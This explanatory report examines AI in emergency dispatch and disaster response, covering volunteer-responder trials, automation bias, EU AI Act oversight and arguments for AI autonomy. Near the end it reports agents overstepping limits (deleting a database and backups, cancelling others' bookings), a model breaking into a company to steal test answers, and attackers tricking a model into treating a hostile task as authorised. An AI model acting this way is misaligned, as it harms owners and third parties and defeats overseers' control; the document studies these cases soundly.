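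The researchers still concluded that the system increases defibrillator use, and blamed the lack of a difference on methodological problems that made the control group too strong (quoted in Healio, 2022). They may be right about the system, but this trial can't show it, because the app alerted volunteers in both groups. The trial is better evidence that people who accept a match won't necessarily follow the plan that comes with it.

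### More CPR, but no more survivors

The largest test of whether these apps save lives is the HeartRunner trial in the Copenhagen region, whose results the European Society of Cardiology announced in August (ESC, 2026). The researchers analysed 2,060 suspected cardiac arrests. In half of them, chosen at random, volunteers were alerted in addition to the usual emergency response.

| Volunteers' estimated travel time | Measure | With alert | Without alert |
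|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 minutes | Alive after 30 days | 15% | 17% |
| 3 to 9 minutes | Alive after 30 days | 13% | 14% |
| 3 to 9 minutes | CPR from a bystander | 86% | 75% |
| 3 to 9 minutes | Shock from a bystander | 14% | 6% |

The app's alerts to volunteers more than doubled defibrillator use in the 3-to-9-minute group and made CPR more common, but did not increase survival. Fredrik Folke, who led the trial, thinks this is because ambulances in the area arrive in about seven minutes, which leaves volunteers little time to make a difference. Also, three-quarters of the patients were getting CPR without the app.

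The trial could have missed a small benefit. Suppose a shock from a bystander raises a patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, an invented figure. If bystanders gave shocks to 8 more patients in every hundred, that would save between one and two lives. With about a thousand patients in each group, chance could shift the difference in survival by around three percentage points in either direction. But the results showed no sign of a benefit, since survival was slightly lower with the alerts.

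Studies without random assignment had looked more promising. Delardes, Gregers and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone‐activated volunteer responders and survival to discharge after out‐of‐hospital cardiac arrests*, examined five and a half years of records from the Australian state of Victoria. After adjusting for differences in risk, they found that patients were 37% more likely to survive if a volunteer arrived before the ambulance.

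The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The Australian study estimates what happens when a volunteer arrives first, while HeartRunner measured the effect of sending an alert, including cases where the ambulance arrived first. An agency deciding whether to buy an app needs HeartRunner's figure. The Australian patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. For example, a volunteer who arrives early is more likely to find a heart that can still respond to a shock.

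Volunteers could matter more where ambulances are slow. Researchers in North America have designed a trial of another app, PulsePoint, in a range of settings. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial* reports that paramedics typically take about seven minutes to arrive in well-run cities but can take more than 14 in the countryside. Evidence that the app saves lives in rural areas would support Folke's explanation.

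### The button that call-takers didn't press

Volunteer apps already do much of their work without human approval. In Stockholm, a dispatcher judged that a call was probably about a cardiac arrest, and the computer then picked volunteers by distance. Nobody checked whether each volunteer suited the patient, which would have taken longer than walking to the patient. The volunteers still decided whether to go.

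The Danish system also needs a call-taker to activate it, and call-takers often don't. *Underutilized Potential of a Nationwide Community First Responder System* (Shahriari, Kjærulf and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,320 cardiac arrests in the Copenhagen region that call-takers had recognised and that met the criteria for an alert. Call-takers activated the system in 57.5% of these cases. A quarter of call-takers activated it in fewer than 48% of their cases, and another quarter in more than 68%.

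Call-takers sometimes had good reason not to activate the system. In *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* (Hildebrandt, 2026), Folke says that a call-taker may see that an ambulance is almost there, or hear that someone is already giving CPR with a defibrillator nearby. Some differences in activation are harder to defend. Among patients over 80, call-takers activated the system for 59.3% of men but 45.5% of women, which surprised the staff. Folke suspects that women's symptoms take longer to recognise, so the ambulance is already close by the time call-takers recognise them, but the researchers are still investigating.

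This is good evidence that a human approval step can be inconsistent without anyone noticing. An automatic rule would treat patients with matching records the same way, but it would also send volunteers to people who no longer needed them. The ambulance service instead made the button easier to reach and discussed the findings with staff, and Folke says activations have since increased.

HeartRunner suggests that a rule to alert volunteers every time might not have saved more lives in Copenhagen, because on average the volunteers seem to have added little to survival there.

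### Ambulances, drones and emergency cash

Most of the research on allocating vehicles hasn't reached a trial. Lee and colleagues describe a model that predicts how long an ambulance will take, so that a call centre can send a defibrillator by drone only where it is likely to help. Its developers estimated that the model would cut the typical response time from 5.8 to 3.9 minutes and avoid up to 30% of drone flights. *Utilising artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems*, a review of work in poorer countries, includes a study that forecast demand for emergency transport in Bangladesh and simulated the results using past data. Simulations like this don't test whether drivers will get lost or dispatchers will ignore the program.

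Relief payments offer better evidence from the field. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government of Togo and the charity GiveDirectly used AI and mobile phone records to find poor people who needed emergency cash. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this method wrongly left out between 4% and 21% fewer people than the location-based alternatives the government had considered. It would have done worse than a full register of households' circumstances, but Togo didn't have one.

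The programme paid people during a national emergency without an official approving each payment. But the researchers measured how well it found the poor, and that depends on how poverty is defined and who has a phone. A pandemic also lasts for months, so staff had time to build the model and check it against surveys, which a county facing a flood tonight would not have.

### Ordinary emergencies and disasters

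Cardiac arrests are much easier to study than disasters. Copenhagen's emergency medical service takes about 130,000 calls a year, and researchers there still needed 16 months to collect 654 usable cases. A county that has one severe flood every twenty years could never run such a trial. The right response to a cardiac arrest is also nearly always the same, and researchers can later check a national register to see whether the dispatcher was correct, whereas no register records which towns officials should have evacuated.

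The results may not carry over to a disaster, and it's hard to say whether the software would help more or less there. Copenhagen's dispatchers could give each caller their full attention and caught most cardiac arrests without help. Kerr County's two dispatchers were overwhelmed, so software that picked out the urgent reports might have helped them far more. But they would have had less time to judge whether an alert was false, and Rastogi's experiment suggests that hurried people accept more of a machine's mistakes.

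Resource matching seems more likely to get worse in a disaster. The volunteer apps rely on working phones, open roads and people who are free to leave home. A flood can remove all three, and many of the volunteers may need rescuing themselves. The Swedish ambulance trial comes closest to disaster conditions because there were too few ambulances, but the typical case involved only two patients. Dispatchers also left out any case where the patients' locations affected the choice, and location may matter more than anything else in a flood.

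### What the reviews found

*AI in Disaster Medicine*, a review by Peralta, Msheik and colleagues published in August 2026, gives an idea of how much of the wider research has got beyond the laboratory. It covered 168 studies of AI for health care in disasters and other emergencies. Thirteen studies included tests on outside data or real cases, and only two included live tests as events unfolded. Thirty-four reported no tests.

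These researchers studied prediction, detection and early warning (61 studies) more than coordination. Eighteen studies were about situational awareness, 17 about coordination, routing and logistics, and 16 about allocating resources, for a total of 51. The review covers only health care and publications in English, so it leaves out much of the work on floods and fires. It also counts how many systems were tested rather than how many succeeded, and an untested system may work well.

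Domfeh and Dancy reached a similar conclusion from the 51 studies they reviewed. They found promising systems for supporting decisions and coordinating tasks, but also problems with scaling them, explaining their output and connecting them to one another. They called for rigorous evaluation in real conditions, which follows from the evidence. They also said that human judgement must remain central in complex emergencies. That may be right, but figures for how accurately a program sorts posts or detects fires can't establish it, because they don't compare a person's decisions with a machine's.

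Testing software on new data isn't enough to show that it helps its users either. The Copenhagen software detected cardiac arrests about as well in live calls (85.0%) as in old recordings (84.1%), but it made no clear difference to what the dispatchers did. Only a test with dispatchers could have shown that, and Peralta and colleagues found just two studies whose main test involved users or a person working with the system.

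Emergency managers could run more of these tests without waiting for a disaster. Many agencies already hold exercises in which staff respond to an imaginary flood or fire. They could give a new tool to half of the teams, chosen at random, present every team with the same confusing mix of calls and gauge readings, and time how long each takes to order the evacuation. Some of the tool's alerts should be false, because staff will have to cope with false alerts in a real disaster.

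## When sorting and matching amount to deciding

In the ambulance trials, a person could consider every case before choosing what to do. In a disaster, there may be far more calls than people can review. Software that only ranks the calls then has a large effect on who gets help, so it's less clear that the software is only an aid.

### Six hundred calls an hour

Suppose a flood brings an emergency call centre 600 calls an hour, and its staff can review 100. Valencia's emergency number once received 2,438 calls in an hour, so 600 is not extreme. A computer answers and transcribes each call, and software ranks the transcripts by how urgent they seem. Dispatchers work down the list from the most urgent, and only a dispatcher can send a boat.

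Sixty of the 600 callers are in immediate danger, and staff can review 100 calls in an hour. If they took the calls in order of arrival, they would reach about 10 of those 60. The software puts 48 of them in the top 100, so staff reach all 48. The other 12 are among the 500 calls nobody reviews in that hour.

Dispatchers can correct only one kind of mistake. Of the 100 calls they review, 52 come from people who aren't in immediate danger, and a dispatcher can notice this and move on. But she can't correct the ranking of the 12 urgent calls outside that 100, because she doesn't know which they are. She is free to open any of the 500 calls, but has no reason to pick one unreviewed call over another.

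Those calls may not be reviewed later either, because 600 new ones that also need review arrive in the next hour. If this continues for six hours and nobody rings back, 3,000 calls will go unreviewed, about 72 of them from people in danger.

The overall improvement can also hide the fact that some callers are worse off. Suppose 10 of the 60 callers in danger speak a language that the computer transcribes badly. The software might put 47 of the other 50 in the top 100, but only one of these ten. Each of the ten would have had a one-in-six chance of a review in order of arrival, and the ranking reduces that to one in ten.

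A person still approves every boat. But leaving someone without a boat also has consequences, and the ranking determines whether that happens to the 500 callers, at least for the hour.

### Accepting advice out of habit

Approval may not mean much even for the calls that staff do review, because people can show automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output instead of checking it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this bias can lead to errors. People may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

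Most of the recent experiments tested medical staff looking at images, not dispatchers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

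| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are alarming, because even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the study compared good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. The researchers also made up the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often, or wrong in ways that are easier or harder to notice.

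People prone to automation bias can still do better with AI than without it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. Roughly, they would gain on average if the AI was right more than about 26% of the time. Students lost more from wrong advice (9.6 points), so for them the AI would have to be right more than about 42% of the time. Most products worth buying should pass that test, though some patients would still be misdiagnosed because wrong advice led someone to change a correct diagnosis.

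Dispatchers don't always defer to software, either. In Copenhagen they often disregarded alerts that turned out to be correct, so a call centre has to measure how its staff respond to a program rather than assume they will trust it too much or too little.

### Too little time or knowledge to object

People need time to question the software's advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

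The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though the resulting errors were larger under it. An earlier report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), gives the average error in these cases as 19.42 without a time limit and 27.79 with one. With 28 experts and 20 images, there were at most about 40 such cases, so this difference is only suggestive.

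The best evidence that human checks can work comes from a simulated intensive care ward in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 doctors each treat six imaginary patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used a mannequin for the patient and a researcher as the nurse. The doctors chose doses of two treatments, saw the doses an AI supposedly recommended, and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give those doses automatically.

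The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The nurse's scripted attempts to change their minds succeeded only 5% of the time. These results are much more encouraging than the mammogram experiment's, and it may have helped that the doctors had settled on their own doses before seeing the AI's.

The doctors also worked under easier conditions than a dispatcher would. They had no time limit, and the researchers expected each case to take about seven minutes. The unsafe recommendations were extreme doses, which a specialist should recognise. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the doctors had good reason to stay alert.

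The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If they behaved the same way with a machine that made one unsafe recommendation in a hundred, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000, along with nearly 290 safe ones. That may be acceptable on a ward with time for a second opinion, but in a flood each needless stop takes time from another caller.

Ten dispatchers sharing 100 calls an hour would have six minutes for each, close to what the doctors had. The centre could have them review all 600 so that no one was left out, but then each call would get one minute. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, an interview study from Norway, found that dispatchers felt compelled to keep calls short because of their workload and a rule that they answer 90% of calls within ten seconds. This left them less time to ask about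 a patient's medical history or consult a colleague. Earlier research in Oslo had found that when dispatchers failed to identify a stroke, they had typically spent only 55 seconds assessing the call.

Lack of knowledge is harder to fix than lack of time. The technician in Valencia who received the river authority's email couldn't judge the figures in it, and he couldn't have judged a program's warning about them any better. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its advice is harder to check. It adds that showing the machine's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes makes people trust wrong advice more. In the simulated ward, doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations but paid no extra attention to the explanations or the patient's chart. They seem to have relied on what they already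 knew about safe doses.

### Checking the calls that nobody reviewed

Supporters of coordination aids can fairly reply that unaided staff leave calls unreviewed too. Without the software, the dispatchers in the example would miss 50 of the 60 people in danger instead of 12. Order of arrival is also a ranking, and it favours people whose phones still work and who rang before the lines filled up. The Norwegian dispatchers had no AI, and some of their patients still got too little attention.

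A computer ranking is also easier to audit than a dispatcher's hurried choices, because it leaves a complete record. After the flood, staff could listen to a random sample of 500 calls that nobody had reviewed. They would expect to find about 12 from people in danger, though the number could range by chance from about 5 to 19. Roughly nine of the 12 would be in the badly transcribed language. Staff would easily notice that pattern, and the centre could fix the problem before the next flood.

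Sampling works less well during the flood. If dispatchers spent five of their 100 reviews on random calls from the bottom 500, they would find someone in danger about once every eight hours, and they would have to skip five calls that the software ranked higher. Even without sampling, they would notice a complete breakdown of the ranking, because the calls at the top would stop being urgent. But a fault that affects one group of callers can go unnoticed all night, so the centre needs to test for it beforehand with recorded calls.

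Dispatchers can also override the ranking, which helps when they learn something that isn't in the software's data. For example, a dispatcher who hears that a campsite is under water could search the transcripts for its name and move those calls up.

The reply is a convincing argument for using the software. It doesn't show that people are still making all the decisions, because an audit in August comes too late to help a caller who was waiting in July.

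### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems include those that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them.

A developer can't avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to a person. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it doesn't change what the system is for. The draft gives examples from emergency services.

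| What the AI does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Flags life-threatening calls in the queue, while a call-taker decides what to do | High-risk |
| Listens to a call and helps the call-taker judge how severe the emergency is | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's spread and recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
| Shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them | Exempt |
| Transcribes calls and picks out keywords | Not covered |
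| Forecasts floods or fires, with no link to dispatching | Not covered |

The first example is very close to the invented call centre. The second describes software much like Copenhagen's.

The law's exemption is for systems that don't pose a significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (the European Commission's *Article 6*). It can cover narrow or preparatory tasks. The draft exempts a tool that interprets weather data to help decide where to station firefighters in advance, if analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm the result. The wildfire tool in the table also supports human decisions, but it recommends where staff should go. If the weather tool ranked places by risk, a busy commander might use both tools in the same way.

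Developers can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several programs, either. The draft treats programs that jointly influence a decision as one system, so a transcription tool that feeds the call ranking would count as part of the ranking system.

SAPEA notes that the list doesn't include general early warning unless it directly affects dispatching. An AI system that sent flood alerts to phones by itself would therefore seem to fall outside this entry, although its alerts could empty a whole town. The law is stricter about a program that ranks calls for a dispatcher. That makes some sense, because a low ranking can deprive a particular person of help, but the legal category therefore doesn't show how much a machine decides.

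### Does the Act ban autonomous decisions?

SAPEA also argues that Article 14 of the Act "rules out fully autonomous decision-making for high-risk tasks", even when time is short in a disaster, but the text is less strict than that. The version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 changes, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they're in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

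None of this requires a person to approve each action beforehand. The oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which implies that some high-risk systems will have autonomy. The article requires confirmation before anyone acts only for the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally verify the match. The legislators could have required the same for ambulances but did not.

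SAPEA is right that a dispatch system that nobody could monitor or stop would violate Article 14. But a system that sent ambulances itself might well comply if a trained supervisor watched it and could cancel any journey. Article 14 therefore appears to require at least a human "on the loop", who can monitor the system and intervene, but not a human "in the loop", who approves each decision. Other laws may require more.

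The article's argument may count more strongly against the invented call centre than against that ambulance system. A supervisor can see where the ambulances are going, but a dispatcher who reviews only the top 100 calls can't tell whether the software is missing a group of callers. To oversee the software effectively, the centre would probably need to sample the other calls.

Emergency services don't have to meet these duties yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems like these. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and by October the standards bodies had published only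 one.

A system already in use when the duties begin is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. A public call centre that installed ranking software today might therefore have more than three and a half years to meet the requirements.

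### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose one of the 12 callers is a man on a roof who drowns before anyone reviews his call. A dispatcher approved every boat that went out that night, but she never knew about him. It is fair to question her about the calls she reviewed, as far as she had the time and training to question the ranking. Blaming her for his death would be unfair and wouldn't protect the next caller, because she couldn't have acted differently.

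But keeping a person involved in a decision can leave her with the blame. Rosbach and colleagues cite unresolved questions about liability as one reason medicine uses AI as an adviser, which leaves the doctor responsible. That is reasonable if she can check the advice, but otherwise she mainly protects the hospital and the developer from blame. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

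The call centre's managers are more responsible, because they told staff to work from the top of the list, decided how many people would be on duty, and could have tested the software on calls in other languages. For the 500 unreviewed calls, the arrangement is much like automated authority, because people set a general rule in advance and nobody approved its effect on a particular caller. The managers should answer for this arrangement as county commissioners would for a flood threshold.

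That comparison holds only if the managers can say what the rule is. They could explain a list that puts callers in rising water above callers with a flooded garage. But if the software learned what counts as urgent from thousands of old calls, perhaps nobody could explain why the man on the roof came 340th. The managers could then answer for testing and adopting the software, but not for its reasons. An agency whose machine acts on its own judgement is in the same position.

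The law can already deal with harm that nobody in charge chose. Employers, for example, often have to pay for harm their staff cause at work. A similar rule for the owners of autonomous machines would compensate the man's family and give agencies a strong reason to test what they buy. But investigators would also want to know why the machine made its choice and whether it would do so again, and they couldn't learn that from a compensation payment.

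A developer might also be at fault. SAPEA explains that if a company builds a call-ranking product on someone else's general-purpose language model, the company has to meet the high-risk requirements and the model's developer has to supply documentation. These duties are meant to prevent harm and don't by themselves determine who pays compensation after a death.

### An aid at 80 calls an hour

One clear line between software that helps people and software that acts on its own is whether a boat can leave without a person's approval. An agency can specify this in a contract and test it. But how much the software decides is a matter of degree. In the Swedish ambulance trial, the software's advice seems to have changed about a quarter of decisions, whereas in the invented flood, five in six calls get no human review.

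How much a ranking program decides can change with the number of calls, even if the software stays the same. On a night with 80 calls an hour, the dispatchers review every one, and the ranking affects only how long each caller waits. At 600 calls an hour, they can't review them all, and the ranking determines which calls nobody reviews. A call centre can find out beforehand how many calls its staff can properly review. Above that number, it should treat the ranking as a rule it has adopted, with written criteria, tests on different groups of callers and a named manager who is responsible for the result.

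## What disasters can show about AI acting without approval

In the flooded call centre, a person approved every boat, but staff could properly review only a small share of the calls. Problems like this lead some people to the much broader conclusion that advanced AI must be free to act in any field because human approval is too slow. They mostly write about war, cybersecurity and the future of AI, not floods.

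### Tools, genies and sovereigns

Much of the vocabulary for AI autonomy comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-term aims without waiting for commands. A tool is software that doesn't pursue goals.

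In a flood, an oracle could tell the incident commander which streets the water will reach. A genie could take the order "empty these two streets" and choose the buses and the route. A sovereign might have a standing instruction to keep the county safe, and decide for itself that the streets needed emptying. A sovereign wouldn't have to be very powerful. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, points out that an AI doing an ordinary office job could be one.

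Oracles and tools are coordination aids if people make the decisions, while a sovereign acts on its own. A genie can also act on its own, because an order to empty a street leaves a lot to its judgement. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that a genie may be safer than a sovereign, partly because it can ask its user questions before and during the task, but a drone can't do that while a ridge blocks its signal.

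The reading guide also describes an "autonomous tool", which runs by itself without pursuing a goal. A siren that sounds when a gauge passes five metres fits this description. The guide suggests that such tools suit only tasks a designer can mostly work out in advance, and automated authority has the same limitation.

Bostrom thought that letting a confined machine act directly, instead of asking it for a plan that people could inspect, would save some time but hardly enough to justify the loss of safety.

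### The argument from speed

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't stick to tool AIs. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed that advanced AI work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. An agent makes the same calculation but acts on the result itself.

Gwern's first argument uses Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the time a share-trading system takes to decide, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast, and a rival system without a person will beat it. The person may also stop adding anything. Gwern reports that in chess matches between mixed teams of people and programs, the people's mistakes increasingly decided games from about 2007.

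The other argument is that agents gather more information, because they can choose what to look at. A program that can send a drone to a ravine will have more information than one that waits for pictures. But a county could let a program send drones and still leave the evacuation decision to a person.

Gwern largely predicts what people will build rather than showing that they should build it. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* likewise says that AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense. Emergency agencies don't compete as trading firms do, so they are under less pressure to remove people from decisions. But they buy many general-purpose products, which may come as agents because other customers want agents.

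*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes a more ambitious version of this argument. The essay, by a pseudonymous blogger who was visiting the research organisation Forethought, argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, which could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than humans. It adds that dealing with some threats may require decisions made "more quickly than the fastest human decision-making".

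At its strongest, the claim is that approval costs more as AI improves. Organisations that keep it will fall behind those that don't, and some threats will do their damage before anyone has read the first alert. The argument needs four premises:

- Human approval is slow compared with the time available.
- The delay does serious harm.
- No lesser remedy, such as a duty officer or a fixed rule, would remove enough of the delay.
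- People can trust the AI's judgement in new situations.

All four have to be true of the same decision. Combining a harmful delay from Kerr County with a dependable machine from Japan's earthquake warnings isn't enough, because that machine couldn't have made the decision Kerr County needed.

### Slow approval and costly delay

Disasters can show that slow approval harmed people. Kerr County and Valencia both lost hours waiting for approval, and an earthquake alert that had to wait for it would reach many people too late.

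But these delays had different causes. Kerr County's officials were asleep, and Valencia's were arguing about wording and legal powers. The earthquake was the only case in which a competent person who was awake and ready to decide would still have been too slow. The general claim is about that kind of slowness, so the longest delays in the floods support it less than they seem to.

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, expect AI to present commanders with decisions faster than anyone can consider them. They predict that commanders will then approve decisions in bundles, accept whatever the machine recommends, or change its settings without permission. One user of Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used to select targets in Gaza, described spending 20 seconds on each target. Kerr County's dispatchers were about as busy, but they were handling radio traffic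 and calls rather than approving a machine's decisions.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that general-purpose AI can save time on analysis only to the extent that people relax their oversight. If so, proper approval would always use up the time the AI saved. This is too pessimistic for much of disaster response, because checking an answer is often quicker than finding it. A dispatcher might need an hour to search hundreds of transcripts for the one caller on a roof, but only a minute to confirm that the software has found him. An evacuation plan is harder to check, because a commander can confirm that the roads are open but not that no better plan exists.

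### Duty officers, default-send rules and fixed triggers

The weakest part of the general claim is that nothing short of letting AI act without approval would be enough. A duty officer could have shortened several of the delays in Kerr County and Valencia, and fixed triggers already work for earthquakes and Rotterdam's storm barrier.

A default-send rule is a compromise between requiring approval and removing it. The alert goes out after, say, ten minutes unless an official cancels it. In the invented flood from the start of this report, authorising the alert took 180 minutes. A default-send rule would save 170 of those minutes, or 94% of the time saved by removing approval, and still leave ten minutes for someone to notice a broken gauge.

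Whether the alert system acts autonomously depends on who or what starts the ten-minute cancellation window. If a gauge starts it under a rule that people wrote, the system is carrying out their decision, and they can still cancel the alert. If an AI judges that a street is in danger and drafts the alert, it is acting autonomously on a night when nobody is awake to cancel, even if the county classifies it differently.

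An article on military AI from the Modern War Institute at West Point recommends the opposite default for dangerous actions, where the system stops if nobody authorises the action in time. It also recommends a separate mechanism to enforce this, so that an enemy who misleads the AI can't also make it bypass the check. Both defaults make sense where they apply, because waking people with a needless siren does far less harm than hitting the wrong building with a missile, which can't be undone.

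People may be unable to approve every action an AI takes, even when they are awake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about agents that plan and act over long tasks, and recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with a person in the loop only for the most consequential decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly suggests limiting what a system can do without further authorisation, so that people can concentrate on decisions with more serious effects. An agency could let an AI reposition search drones on its own, have a supervisor monitor its ambulance dispatches, and require a person to approve moving anyone out of a nursing home.

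So an AI need not be free to do anything just because people can't approve everything it does. But these remedies rely on people who can still do their part. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who approve one request after another stop paying attention, and that long use of automation weakens the skills they need to step in. It recommends that developers build in pauses for thought, and that employers rotate staff and keep them in practice. A duty officer who orders an evacuation once in twenty years would need regular exercises even without AI, because she gets so little practice on the job.

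The strongest disaster example for letting AI act without approval, rather than adopting a lesser remedy, is still a drone that has lost contact with its operators. Nobody has measured how often rescuers face this situation.

### Trusting a machine in a new situation

Systems that follow fixed rules provide almost no evidence about a machine's judgement. The barrier at Rotterdam could work perfectly for a century without showing whether an AI would notice that people calling from beside a creek with no water gauge were in danger.

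Some of the most relevant evidence comes from AI agents outside disaster response. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes three incidents from 2026. One agent ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. An unreleased OpenAI model that was supposed to take a hacking test in isolation broke into another company to steal the answers. A third agent got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. OpenAI also reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had gone beyond routine instructions.

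As Raghavan and Schneier point out, the AI completed its task each time, but in a way its controllers hadn't intended. Something similar could happen in a flood if a county told an agent to find ten boats and it cancelled a neighbouring county's booking to get them. Making the agent better at finding boats wouldn't prevent that, because the mistake would be about what it was allowed to do.

The three incidents show that a success rate is incomplete evidence of good judgement, because a test that checked only whether the agent got the gym place, or the boats, would have recorded a success. We can't infer from them how often agents misbehave, since nobody has compared them with all the tasks that agents did properly.

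Some people who expect AI to take over important decisions accept that it must earn trust first. Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that an AI has no hidden aims, a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company, and a period in which people make the big decisions in consultation with AI. Bentham's Bulldog also says that current AIs lack the stable preferences they would need for this role, so the essay doesn't support letting today's systems run an evacuation alone.

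Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is closer to the claim about speed. It predicts that not deferring to AI will become uncompetitive and infeasible for more and more decisions, partly because AIs only as capable as top experts might work more than 30 times as fast. But it also says that deferring in a rush would be very risky, and that gaining more time for safety work would be much better.

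Disaster response could provide some of the record these writers want, because investigators can usually find out after a flood where the water went and whether a drone searched the right valley. But Redwood is most concerned with work whose quality people can't easily check, such as deciding how to make the next generation of AI safe. If an AI passed hundreds of flood trials, it would have shown good judgement about floods, but that would be only limited evidence of how well it would do this other work.

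### Storms don't adapt, but attackers do

Disasters are a poor guide to war and cybersecurity because a human attacker, unlike a storm, may study the response and adapt to it.

The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed*, an opinion article, argues that AI can cut the time for gathering and interpreting information almost to nothing, but human decisions still take as long as before, so an enemy willing to remove the person would be much faster. The article applies this argument only to certain decisions, mainly using the example of defending computer networks. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026.

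Evidence that people can approve an AI's actions quickly enough in a flood doesn't show that they can do so in a cyberattack. If approval takes an hour, a county with six hours' warning of a flood still has time to act, but a company whose attackers need 20 minutes doesn't. AI could also make cyberattacks faster over the next five years, but it won't have much effect on how fast rivers rise.

Attackers also make fixed rules less useful. When a county publishes the level that triggers its alert, the bus company can prepare, but an attacker who knows that level can stay just below it, or trigger the alert every night until the staff disable it. So the lesser remedies that work for floods may not work as well against attackers.

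The same attackers can also feed an AI false information, which makes its own judgement harder to trust. The Modern War Institute's article describes attackers who tricked a model into treating a hostile task as an authorised exercise. Clever opponents therefore give more reason to think that people and rules are too slow or too rigid, but also more reason to doubt that an AI would do better alone.

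A county can also prepare for a flood by checking its alert threshold against decades of past ones and rehearsing what happens when the alert goes out. Someone facing a new kind of cyberattack has no such history, so fixed rules may be harder to write for such attacks than their success in disasters suggests. But disaster officials aren't always well prepared. Officials in Valencia, for example, had never used their phone alert system. Cyberattacks are also easier to prepare for in one respect, because a company can replay thousands of them on a copy of its network.

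It also matters whether people can reverse an action. The Cipher Brief article contrasts repairing a flaw in one isolated computer with firing a weapon. A company could let a program install repairs on isolated computers and undo any that caused trouble. The program would then have authority to act automatically under a rule the company had written.

### When AI speeds up everything else

Approval is only one of many things that slow disaster agencies down, so past disasters may understate how much of a bottleneck it will become. In the invented flood, sensing the danger, passing on the information and sending the alert took 70 minutes. If a capable duty officer needed only five more minutes to approve the alert, approval would be a small part of the total delay, but it would become a larger part as AI sped up the other steps.

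| Speed of the other steps | Time for those steps | Time for approval | Approval's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 70 minutes | 5 minutes | 7% |
| 10 times as fast | 7 minutes | 5 minutes | 42% |
| 100 times as fast | 0.7 minutes | 5 minutes | 88% |

The officer still takes five minutes in the last row, although her share of the time has grown. If the water is two hours away, those minutes matter no more than they did before. Her larger share shows where any further time savings would have to come from, but not whether anyone needs them, so it doesn't by itself make her the main problem.

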